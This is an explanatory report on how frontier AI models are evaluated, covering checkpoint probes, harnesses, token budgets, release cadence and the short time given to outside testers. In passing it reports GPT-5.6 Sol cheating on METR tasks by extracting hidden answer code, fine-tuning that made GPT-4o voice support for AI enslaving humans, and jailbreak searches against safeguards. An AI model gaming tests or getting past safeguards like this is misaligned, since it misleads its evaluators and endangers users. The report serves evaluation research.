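Hangya and colleagues advise developers to keep running some written tests. When they predicted a checkpoint's written score from its multiple-choice score and the three previous pairs of results, the average error was at most 5.4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to notice a serious problem in training, but a five-point error could easily change a decision based on a threshold score.

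### Predicting scores without any answers

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) goes further by predicting a checkpoint's performance without having it answer questions. The method uses a probe, a small network that takes the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly. To train the probe, the developer has one checkpoint answer thousands of questions several times each and records its success rate on every question. Later checkpoints only have to process each question once.

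The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a question the checkpoint usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a checkpoint of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, the probe averaged 0.79 across six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval. Predictions from the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, averaged 0.58. A probe trained early in the run still scored 0.75 on the final checkpoint, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one for each checkpoint.

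For the base model, which has had no post-training, the time per checkpoint fell from 0.78 hours to 0.05 hours, or from about 47 minutes to 3. The preparation takes much longer. Liu and colleagues write the total time for N checkpoints as:

**T = T_init + N × t_eval**

A probe takes time to prepare (T_init) and then time to evaluate each checkpoint (t_eval). Ordinary evaluation needs no preparation, so a probe saves time overall when the number of checkpoints, N, is greater than T_init divided by the time saved per checkpoint. For the base model's probe, collecting answers took 5.9 hours and training took 2.5 hours, for a total of 8.4 hours. The probe saves 0.73 hours per checkpoint, so it takes less total time than ordinary evaluation from the 12th checkpoint onward (8.4 / 0.73 = 11.5).

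Liu and colleagues give break-even points for the other two models. The approximate evaluation times in the last two rows of the table are calculated from those points and the preparation times.

| Model | Preparation, hours | Ordinary evaluation per checkpoint, hours | Speed-up per checkpoint | Checkpoints to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.4 | 0.78 | 15.6× | 12 |
| Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 38.1 | about 3.5 | 61.4× | 11 |
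| Reasoning | 114.6 | about 13 | 231.8× | 9 |

The speed-ups leave out the time needed to prepare the probe, so the total saving is smaller. For 20 checkpoints of the base model, ordinary evaluation would take 15.6 hours and the probe 9.4. For 154 checkpoints, as many as each Pythia model has, ordinary evaluation would take about 120 hours and the probe about 16, making the probe about 7.5 times faster. For 20 checkpoints of the reasoning model, ordinary evaluation would take around 260 hours and the probe 116, almost all of it spent collecting the first set of answers. A developer who tests only five or six checkpoints would lose time by training a probe.

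Testing a random sample of questions would also be much faster than running the full test, and needs no preparation. Liu and colleagues calculated that a developer evaluating 50 checkpoints could run about 2% of the questions on each, using the same total compute as a probe. The probe's estimates were closer to the full scores overall. On MMLU, the error was 1.6 percentage points for the probe and 3.2 for the sample.

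The probe is less good at measuring the size of a change. Liu and colleagues deliberately damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, which reduced its actual average score from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. The probe detected the damage but predicted less than a third of the actual drop, so an alarm set to go off when the predicted score fell by ten points would not have gone off.

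An old probe's predictions can also be too high or too low even when it still ranks questions fairly well. On Apertus, another openly available model, a probe from an early checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.74 on the last checkpoint, compared with 0.79 for a new probe, and its squared error was 26% higher. These errors may not matter for steering, but if the probe is used for a danger threshold, the developer would have to check it against real answers from time to time, which adds to T_init.

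### What an unfinished checkpoint can hide

Even a perfect measurement of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may understate how capable the model will soon be, because the checkpoint hasn't yet been through learning-rate decay. In this process, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of the run.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with 1 billion weights. One was trained for exactly 40 billion tokens, with full learning-rate decay, and the other was a checkpoint saved after 40 billion tokens of a longer run. On simple language tests, the complete model scored 49.4% and the checkpoint 49.1%. After the same short fine-tuning, both models attempted each of the easiest problems in a maths benchmark 16 times. The complete model solved 18.0% of the problems at least once, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

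Both models were small and bad at maths, so the size of this gap is little evidence of how large it would be in a frontier model. Qi and colleagues also compared the checkpoint with a shorter complete run, not with the final model of its own run, which had seen four times as much data. But the pattern is worrying for early warning, because the cheap tests showed almost no difference. The gap appeared only after fine-tuning and repeated attempts, which a determined user would try.

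A developer can deal with this by copying the checkpoint, completing the learning-rate decay on the copy, and giving it some post-training before testing it. Heron would need post-training anyway to use a harness, since a raw pretraining checkpoint only continues text. Each early-warning test therefore requires making a new variant as well as running the test. Heron's developer might run cheap question sets on a hundred checkpoints to steer the run, but could probably afford to prepare and test only a few in this way.

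The shortcuts for question sets may not help with those few. The researchers tested them on questions with short answers or self-contained problems, and Hangya and colleagues left out safety tests because they considered their models too small for such tests. Liu and colleagues define success as one correct response to one prompt. The result of a long agentic task also depends on what the tools return and how the model recovers from mistakes, and a probe given only the opening prompt has no information about either. Multiple choice doesn't suit these tasks either, because nobody can write out four complete hacking attempts in advance when each step depends on the last. Ndzomga's method of dropping uninformative tasks does work for agents, but each remaining task must still run in full.

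Tests for deception are even harder to shorten, because they measure what a model does when it has a choice. If the tester supplies the options, the model no longer has to come up with the deceptive one itself. A shorter version might still be useful, but a developer would have to compare it with full tests on several checkpoints before relying on it.

Anthropic says it generally evaluates multiple snapshots, without committing to a number or an interval. OpenAI tied its alignment tests of Astra to wider use inside the company rather than to a date.

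The reliability of the trend that Anthropic uses to judge risk depends on which snapshots it includes. If some come from before the end of learning-rate decay and others from after post-training, part of the apparent growth in a skill will come from these final stages of training. A developer could misread this as a sudden jump. If it has only the early snapshots, it could underestimate how capable the finished model will be.

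## Testing variants and product configurations

After choosing a launch candidate from Heron's checkpoints, the developer still has more than one configuration to test, because it can turn the candidate into several variants and put each one into several products. Each kind of variant raises a different question.

| Variant | What the developer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Safeguards-removed | What could someone do with the model after getting past its refusals? |
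| Smaller or compressed | Has it lost the dangerous skills, and does it still refuse reliably? |
| Specialised, for example in coding | Has the extra training raised a dangerous skill above the original's level? |
| Fine-tuned by a customer | Has the customer's training weakened refusals or changed behaviour elsewhere? |

A smaller model can still be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship called Sol, a cheaper model called Terra and a faster one called Luna. OpenAI rated all three "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. It had never before given a High rating to the smaller models in a family.

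Variants can also share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, describes new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so customers were using two different versions of Sol at the same time.

Customers' own variants don't exist yet when the developer tests the model. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can make more variants than anyone could test.

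### Why one release needs two rounds

Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, as with GPT-6 Astra's answers on laboratory know-how. SecureBio had the same problem in April 2026, when it had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for about a week, with the biological content filters off but the trained refusals still in place. On one set of agentic tasks, the newer checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints, but refusals made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge.

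Testers can correct a score by leaving out the refused questions, but the remaining questions may be few and unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of one question set and still ranked above GPT-5.5 on the corrected score. Deciding what counts as a refusal is also hard, since GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it couldn't help and then did part of the task.

SecureBio couldn't tell from the GPT-5.5 checkpoints how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful prompts in the real product. The newer checkpoint refused fewer of these prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had its content filters on during the test.

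One release needs at least two rounds of testing, one to measure capability on a variant with safeguards removed and one to measure refusals and filters on the version that customers will use. The two rounds may also need different settings. For the August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to match the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at the highest, to estimate the upper limit of capability.

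An OpenAI experiment suggests that testing a model without safeguards gives a fair measure of the capability an attacker could get. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Without safeguards, Sol solved 83.6% of the hacking tasks in the CyberGym benchmark, and 83.0% when OpenAI used the best jailbreak it had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further fixes.

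Testing safeguards can be very expensive. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks, nearly half as many as Ai2 used for the final training runs of the whole Olmo 3 family, although the chips may differ. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks for more than a month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported.

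### The versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that SecureBio tested

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both rounds. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints but reports results only for the one OpenAI had described as the representative launch candidate and for a railfree variant of it. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the whole pre-release assessment.

| Test | Version |
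|---|---|
| Question sets | Launch candidate, with and without the Codex harness |
| Agentic tasks | Launch candidate and railfree variant |
| Open-ended probing by experts | Railfree variant |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | Released model |

The railfree variant made the biggest difference on an agentic task that the launch candidate refused outright. The variant's score on that task was the highest SecureBio had recorded. The gap was much smaller for rebuilding published research software, where SecureBio reports 82% for Sol and OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree variant.

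The Codex harness seems to have added very little on the question sets. Without it, Sol scored about 54%, 60% and 68% on three of them. According to OpenAI, Sol's best scores in any configuration were 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%. This is unsurprising, since question sets don't require long runs with tools. A tester short of money could probably run question sets in one harness and compare harnesses only on agentic tasks.

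OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio then tested its biological safeguards. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. These results came too late to inform the decision on the limited release, but a staged release does give testers some time to examine the finished safeguards before the public gets access.

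### How much the harness changes

Harnesses matter much more on agentic tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model repeats less work.

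The lower score came from the maximum reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning switched off. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. A tester who used the Standard harness at maximum effort because they expected it to be Astra's strongest configuration would have underestimated Astra's performance by 37 percentage points.

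Results like this also make models hard to compare. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing its conversations. Yet many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web points out that the scores come from different tests. Part of the apparent progress between the models came from a change of harness.

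A harness can change the cost of an evaluation even more than it changes the score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a $22,000 study by Exgentic that found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. If Heron's cheapest configuration costs $100 to run on a benchmark and its most expensive costs 33 times as much, testing both costs $3,400. A developer who multiplied the cheapest price by the number of configurations would estimate only $200.

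More expensive configurations don't reliably score higher. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and harness scored 40% and cost $1,577, while another scored 42% and cost $171. The two combinations used different models as well as different harnesses. However, the survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites a study called HarnessTax that kept the model the same, and costs still differed substantially between harnesses with similar success rates.

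Chance makes it harder to tell which configuration is best. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. A developer who runs each of Heron's four configurations only once could easily pick one that scored highest by chance.

Scoring rules can also affect the result. METR had access to Sol's final checkpoint, a railfree version and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. It tried to estimate the length of software tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considers neither figure robust. It believes the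 harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a new harness may change both the score and how much testers can trust it.

### Token budgets

A model may score low only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right. When a conversation grew too long, software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model.

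| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

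The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The results with feedback may be the better guide to hacking risk, because a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, while a real user often can't check an answer to an exam question.

Even the largest token budgets looked too small for hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used earlier data from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off sooner, while newer ones generally kept improving. A fixed token budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, making the new model look like a smaller advance than it is.

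Fortunately, a tester doesn't need a separate set of runs for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues record the number of tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its final score. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then:

**S(t) = (sum of the scores of attempts that reached their final score within t tokens) / (number of attempts)**

Suppose Heron attempts a task five times, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. It succeeds after 0.5 million, 2 million and 8 million tokens, and fails twice. Its success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million, so the developer can estimate performance at all three budgets by running only the largest. This works if Heron would have acted the same way with a smaller budget, which may not be true of an agent that knows its budget and plans around it.

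*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the same idea to money by replaying finished attempts under a limit of $0.80 each. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, agents that spent more didn't necessarily do better. They often paid for further searches after they had missed the crucial evidence.

According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. The paper presents a tool called optstop, which stops repeating a test when the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the estimates. The named benchmarks cover maths, science questions and writing, so the reduction could be different for long hacking tasks. Testers who plan only a few repeats also have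 fewer runs to cut. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires more data, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success.

### Testing the strongest version as a ceiling

Even with these savings, a developer can't give every variant a full assessment in every configuration. It can instead test the strongest variant in its strongest configuration and treat the result as a ceiling for all the others. This bounding argument has three premises:

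1. The developer can identify the strongest variant at the dangerous task.
2. The tests bring out nearly everything that variant can do in any configuration a user could set up.
3. A version below the danger threshold is acceptable even if its safeguards fail.

If all three are true and the strongest version is below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to assess the rest in full. For Heron's three variants and four configurations, one full assessment could replace twelve, although the developer would still need cheaper tests to find the strongest version.

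OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity for all three GPT-5.6 models after running the most expensive evaluation on only the largest, Sol. Sol spent several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used software but didn't produce a working critical-severity attack on any of it. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on cheaper tests, such as a set of 63 hacking challenges.

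The strongest variant can differ from one skill to another. GPT-5.5 Pro beat Sol by 16.5% to 13.7% at designing DNA sequences, but solved none of the problems in a protein-binding test on which Sol scored 7.6%. Terra also beat Sol on OpenAI's 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, with 84.1%, but this is weak evidence of greater skill because the score counts refusals as correct answers and the margin of error is about 9 points either way. A developer should therefore choose the strongest variant separately for each danger, using a cheap test that resembles the expensive one.

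Finding the strongest configuration is harder. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that maximum reasoning effort can be the wrong choice, and the security tests in *Beyond Success Rate* show that a larger budget doesn't always help. OpenAI itself describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do, since better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. The bounding argument needs an upper bound, so the developer has to leave room for whatever the tests missed:

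**measured score + allowance for missed capability < danger threshold**

If Heron scores 50% and the threshold is 60%, the argument fails with an allowance of 12 points, which is about the average gain on FrontierMath from using ten times as many tokens. If Heron scores 20%, the argument holds even with a much larger error. Bounding is therefore most useful for dangerous capabilities that a model is still far from reaching.

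### Safeguards and fine-tuning

Once the strongest version is above a threshold, its score can no longer be used to show that the others are below it. Each version that might also be above the threshold needs its own test of safeguards, because the most capable version may not have the weakest safeguards. These are some of OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 family, where a higher score is safer.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
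|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding graphic gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Safe replies about self-harm in long adversarial conversations | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Resisting malicious instructions in search results and tool outputs | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Luna was weakest on three of the four tests, but Sol was weakest on self-harm, so results from any one model would have been misleading about another. Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model, so showing that Sol's classifiers work provides limited evidence that Terra's do.

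Fine-tuning is a harder case because it can change behaviour far outside the subject of the training. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

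A customer could therefore fine-tune Heron for a narrow coding job and get a model that behaves badly in conversation. Testing the variant only on code or relying on the original model's safety results would miss the problem. At a minimum, the developer or customer would need to rerun a broad set of safety tests after fine-tuning, whatever the law requires of people who modify a model.

A defender of the bounding argument can reply that the ceiling measures skill rather than good behaviour. Betley and colleagues changed what GPT-4o was inclined to do, but their result doesn't show that it became more skilled at anything dangerous. The developer measures Heron's ceiling on a variant with its safeguards removed, which is already willing to help with a cyberattack. If that variant can't carry out the attack, a customer's variant with the same skills can't either, however badly it behaves.

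This reply works for fine-tuning that weakens refusals or changes a model's inclinations, but not for fine-tuning that teaches new skills. A customer with a large collection of successful attacks might train Heron to do things the safeguards-removed variant couldn't. The developer can allow for some of this by training its own test variant on the dangerous subject before measuring the ceiling. That means building and testing another variant, and a customer with better data could still exceed the measured ceiling.

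## Release cadence and the time an evaluation takes

Once a developer has chosen which versions to test, it has to finish testing them before they are out of date. Release cadence is how often a developer ships a new version. If an assessment takes four weeks and the developer releases a new model every eight weeks, one team of testers spends half its year on that developer, however cheap the computing is.

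### OpenAI's releases from December 2025 to November 2026

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

The average gap depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases:

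**mean gap = (date of last release − date of first release) / (number of releases − 1)**

The mean gap between releases for the seven models is 341 / 6, or about 57 days. Up to GPT-6 Astra, it was 53 days. The mean is the same whether GPT-5.6's release date is taken as 26 June, when trusted organisations got it, or 9 July, when everyone else did.

The choice of what to count as a release affects the mean gap much more. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, raises the mean to 68 days. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August and added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card in September. Counting each of these additions as a release lowers the mean to 43 days. Testers also have to plan for the shortest gap, which was 28 days.

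Other developers release models on their own schedules, and the same outside testers often work with several of them. In 2026, METR and AISI each tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Where the figure of 20 business days comes from

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. NPR reports that, under the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, says testers should also have enough access and resources, control their own methods and analysis, and disclose conflicts of interest. They should publish how long they had access and explain how any shortage of time affected their conclusions. This last rule is a main reason the public knows how short some tests have been.

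Under the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign the code promise evaluators enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter too gives a figure of 20 business days, as an example of the minimum that is appropriate for most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a requirement, but under the code's wording a developer could argue that a particular test needs less time.

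Signatories also have to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that search early and find nobody suitable. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that ran the call and then the tests would need 40 business days, or 56 calendar days, which is almost exactly OpenAI's mean gap. A developer releasing models at that pace therefore has to look for testers while the model is still in training, or keep the same ones from release to release.

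People's work takes up most of the 20 days. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses by running existing benchmarks and trying familiar ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Evaluators usually don't have time to invent a new test, build a harness for it or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. If Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, fails a hacking task because a tool in the harness crashed, the tester needs time to notice the crash, repair the tool and run the task again. Otherwise, the crash leaves a low score that looks like a lack of skill.

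Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so a longer period means more expert hours. A testing organization could also assign twice as many people for half as long. That would work well for reading transcripts, which people can divide among themselves, but badly for repairing and rerunning a test, where each step must finish before the next can start.

### How many developers one team can cover

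Twenty business days take up 28 calendar days. The share of a team's year that this fills is:

**team load = number of developers × calendar days per release / mean gap in days**

| Mean gap between releases | One developer | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days (smaller releases included) | 65% | 130% |
| 53 days (up to GPT-6 Astra) | 53% | 106% |
| 57 days (up to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 49% | 98% |
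| 68 days (without GPT-5.3-Codex) | 41% | 82% |

Testing two developers that release models as often as OpenAI would therefore take a team the whole year, leaving no time for holidays or for building the next set of tests. A team here means the specialists in one field, such as biology, so an organisation that tests for several dangers needs several teams.

A load below 100% doesn't guarantee that the work will fit. Suppose two developers each release a model every 56 days and each gives the team the last 28 days before release for testing. The two test periods avoid overlapping only if one developer releases exactly halfway between the other's releases. On any other schedule, the team has to test two models at once for part of the time and has nothing to test for an equally long part.

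Shorter periods overlap less often. If both developers give the team *w* days in a cycle of *T* days, and their schedules have nothing to do with each other, then:

**chance of an overlap = 2w / T** (as long as 2w is no greater than T)

With eight days each in a 56-day cycle, the chance is 29%. Short tests therefore help a small field cover so many models. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Hiring can ease the shortage only slowly. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the assurance consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers, which makes independent testers harder to find.

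### How long outside testers had

In practice, testers have had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

The best-documented cases are SecureBio's tests of three OpenAI models. The first row of the table counts all weekdays from 2 to 9 April 2026, including any public holidays.

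| Model | Time for testing | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 weekdays of access | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days of access, 5 agreed | 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 weekdays from first access to final report | 75% |

SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report indicates that automated tests fit easily into a week. SecureBio asked the newer of its two checkpoints 322 questions on practical virology at least ten times each, for a total of over 3,000 answers, and the score had a stated uncertainty of only 0.3 percentage points. It also ran nine protein-design tasks at least 20 times each, although refusals spoiled many of those runs.

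Expert work took far less time. Three specialists questioned the models for about 22 hours in total, or less than four hours per person for each checkpoint if they divided the time evenly. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards, so it remained uncertain whether a determined user could get round them. More computing power would have done little to close either gap.

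But a longer period might not have been enough by itself. Three people working full-time for six weekdays have 144 hours, and the specialists spent about 22 of those talking to the models. Some of the rest presumably went on preparation and analysis, and experts may have other commitments they can't drop at a week's notice. Earlier notice could therefore help a tester as much as longer access.

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Even if access begins the day notice is given, 14 days include only ten business days, half the number AEF-1 recommends. Kasten expects the problem to get worse.

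SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. According to the disclosure that NPR describes, SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment and then got four days, a fifth less than agreed.

The GPT-6.2 Astra test, two months later, was longer, and SecureBio had time to find a weakness and see OpenAI fix it, which would hardly have been possible in four days. But the updated launch-candidate configurations arrived only 11 days before the release, so no outside tester could have spent 20 business days on them.

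### Why the periods are short

Charnock and colleagues list several reasons for developers to keep outside tests brief. Staff have to supervise the testers and set up secure access, a leak could expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a long test may delay the release. The model can also change so much over 20 business days that the version tested is too different from the final product.

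Developers also see outside tests as an addition to their own. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report on its members' practices, gives them a similar role. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, use independent methods and supply missing expertise. On this view, a week can be enough because the developer has already done most of the testing. OpenAI did spend longer on Astra than SecureBio could. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an early assessment that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, the company concluded that it had.

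Critics attribute the short testing periods to the companies' power over testers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR has disclosed a milder form of the same problem, which is that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. A tester that refuses a four-day assessment may get no access at all, and its competitors may accept the same terms.

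The objection that models change is strong, as the late GPT-6.2 configurations show. The objection about delay is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a new Heron model is ready for outside testing every 57 days, on days 0, 57 and 114. With six days of testing, the models go on sale on days 6, 63 and 120. With 28 days, they go on sale on days 28, 85 and 142. Each model reaches customers 22 days later, but they still get a new one every 57 days because the developer can train the next model while outsiders test the previous one.

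Those 22 days could put a developer at a disadvantage if a competitor doesn't wait, but a rule that applied to every developer would remove much of it. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. But a compliance audit is different from a test of a new model, and a developer could presumably pass the audit after giving its testers only a week.

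The release date alone doesn't explain why SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 was so short. SecureBio's access ended on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. If access had continued until the day before release, SecureBio would have had 15 weekdays instead of six, without delaying the release. However, OpenAI would have had to support the testers for longer, and the last findings might have come too late to change much.

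### Ways of keeping up

Testers and developers have several ways to close the gap between 20 business days and the time testers get, and which ones help depends on what is in short supply.

| Approach | Computing time | Expert hours | Calendar time before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping repeats early | Saves a lot | Saves little | Saves some if runs have to queue |
| Choosing tasks of medium difficulty | Saves about half or more | Saves some, with fewer transcripts to check | Saves some if runs have to queue |
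| Reusing test software | Saves little | Saves a lot | Saves days or weeks of set-up |
| Giving earlier access | Adds some, because tests run twice | Adds some | Gains weeks |
| Embedding evaluators | No direct saving | No direct saving | Gains the notice period |
| Releasing to a limited group first | No saving | No saving | Gains days or weeks |
| Covering fewer models | Saves | Saves | Leaves more time for each model covered |

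#### Fewer runs

The case for stopping early rests on how unevenly uncertainty shrinks. Rearranging the earlier formula for the margin of error gives the number of runs a tester needs to estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m* either way:

**runs needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²**

Estimating Heron's success rate with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes 97 runs on a task it solves half the time and 19 on a task it solves 95% of the time. The tester doesn't know these rates beforehand, so a fixed plan has to include 97 runs of each task, 78 more than the second task needs.

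Optstop, a tool from AISI, decides while an evaluation is running whether to stop it early. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut planned runs by 57–97%. It tracks uncertainty across repeated runs of one task and across all the tasks in a group, using a statistical model that combines the tasks and accounts for some having had fewer runs than others. If an estimate never becomes precise or stable enough, the evaluation completes all its planned runs.

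AISI tried the tool in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high expected performance. A tester who doesn't trust it yet can first apply it to a finished evaluation, or run it during a normal one to see what it would have saved. The tasks have to run in random order, because starting with the easy ones would make the early estimates misleading.

Stopping early is dangerous when successes are rare. If Heron completes a serious cyberattack in 0.5% of attempts, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and a rule that stopped there would probably record that Heron can't do it. It takes about 600 attempts to reduce the chance of missing the skill to 5%. Because optstop stops less readily when the success rate is below 1%, it saves least on some of the tests that matter most for safety.

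Using optstop does not necessarily produce an answer sooner, either. It needs results from some runs before it can cancel others, and a tester with four days and plenty of machines would start every run at once, leaving none to cancel. The tool is most useful to testers who have a limited computing budget, or whose runs are delayed by a shortage of machines or by the developer's limits on how fast they can query the model.

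Another way to save computing is to run only tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga's selection removed 44–70% of the tasks, which reduces the computing a benchmark needs by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 if the remaining tasks use an average amount. AISI points out that optstop, unlike most such methods, needs no earlier record of how difficult each task is and leaves every task eligible.

A tester could use both methods, but the savings probably wouldn't multiply, because Optstop saves most on tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Selecting tasks by difficulty already removes many of those, and the tasks that remain tend to need more repeats. Like the shortcuts for testing checkpoints during training, both methods save only on automated tests, the part of an evaluation that SecureBio could already fit into a week.

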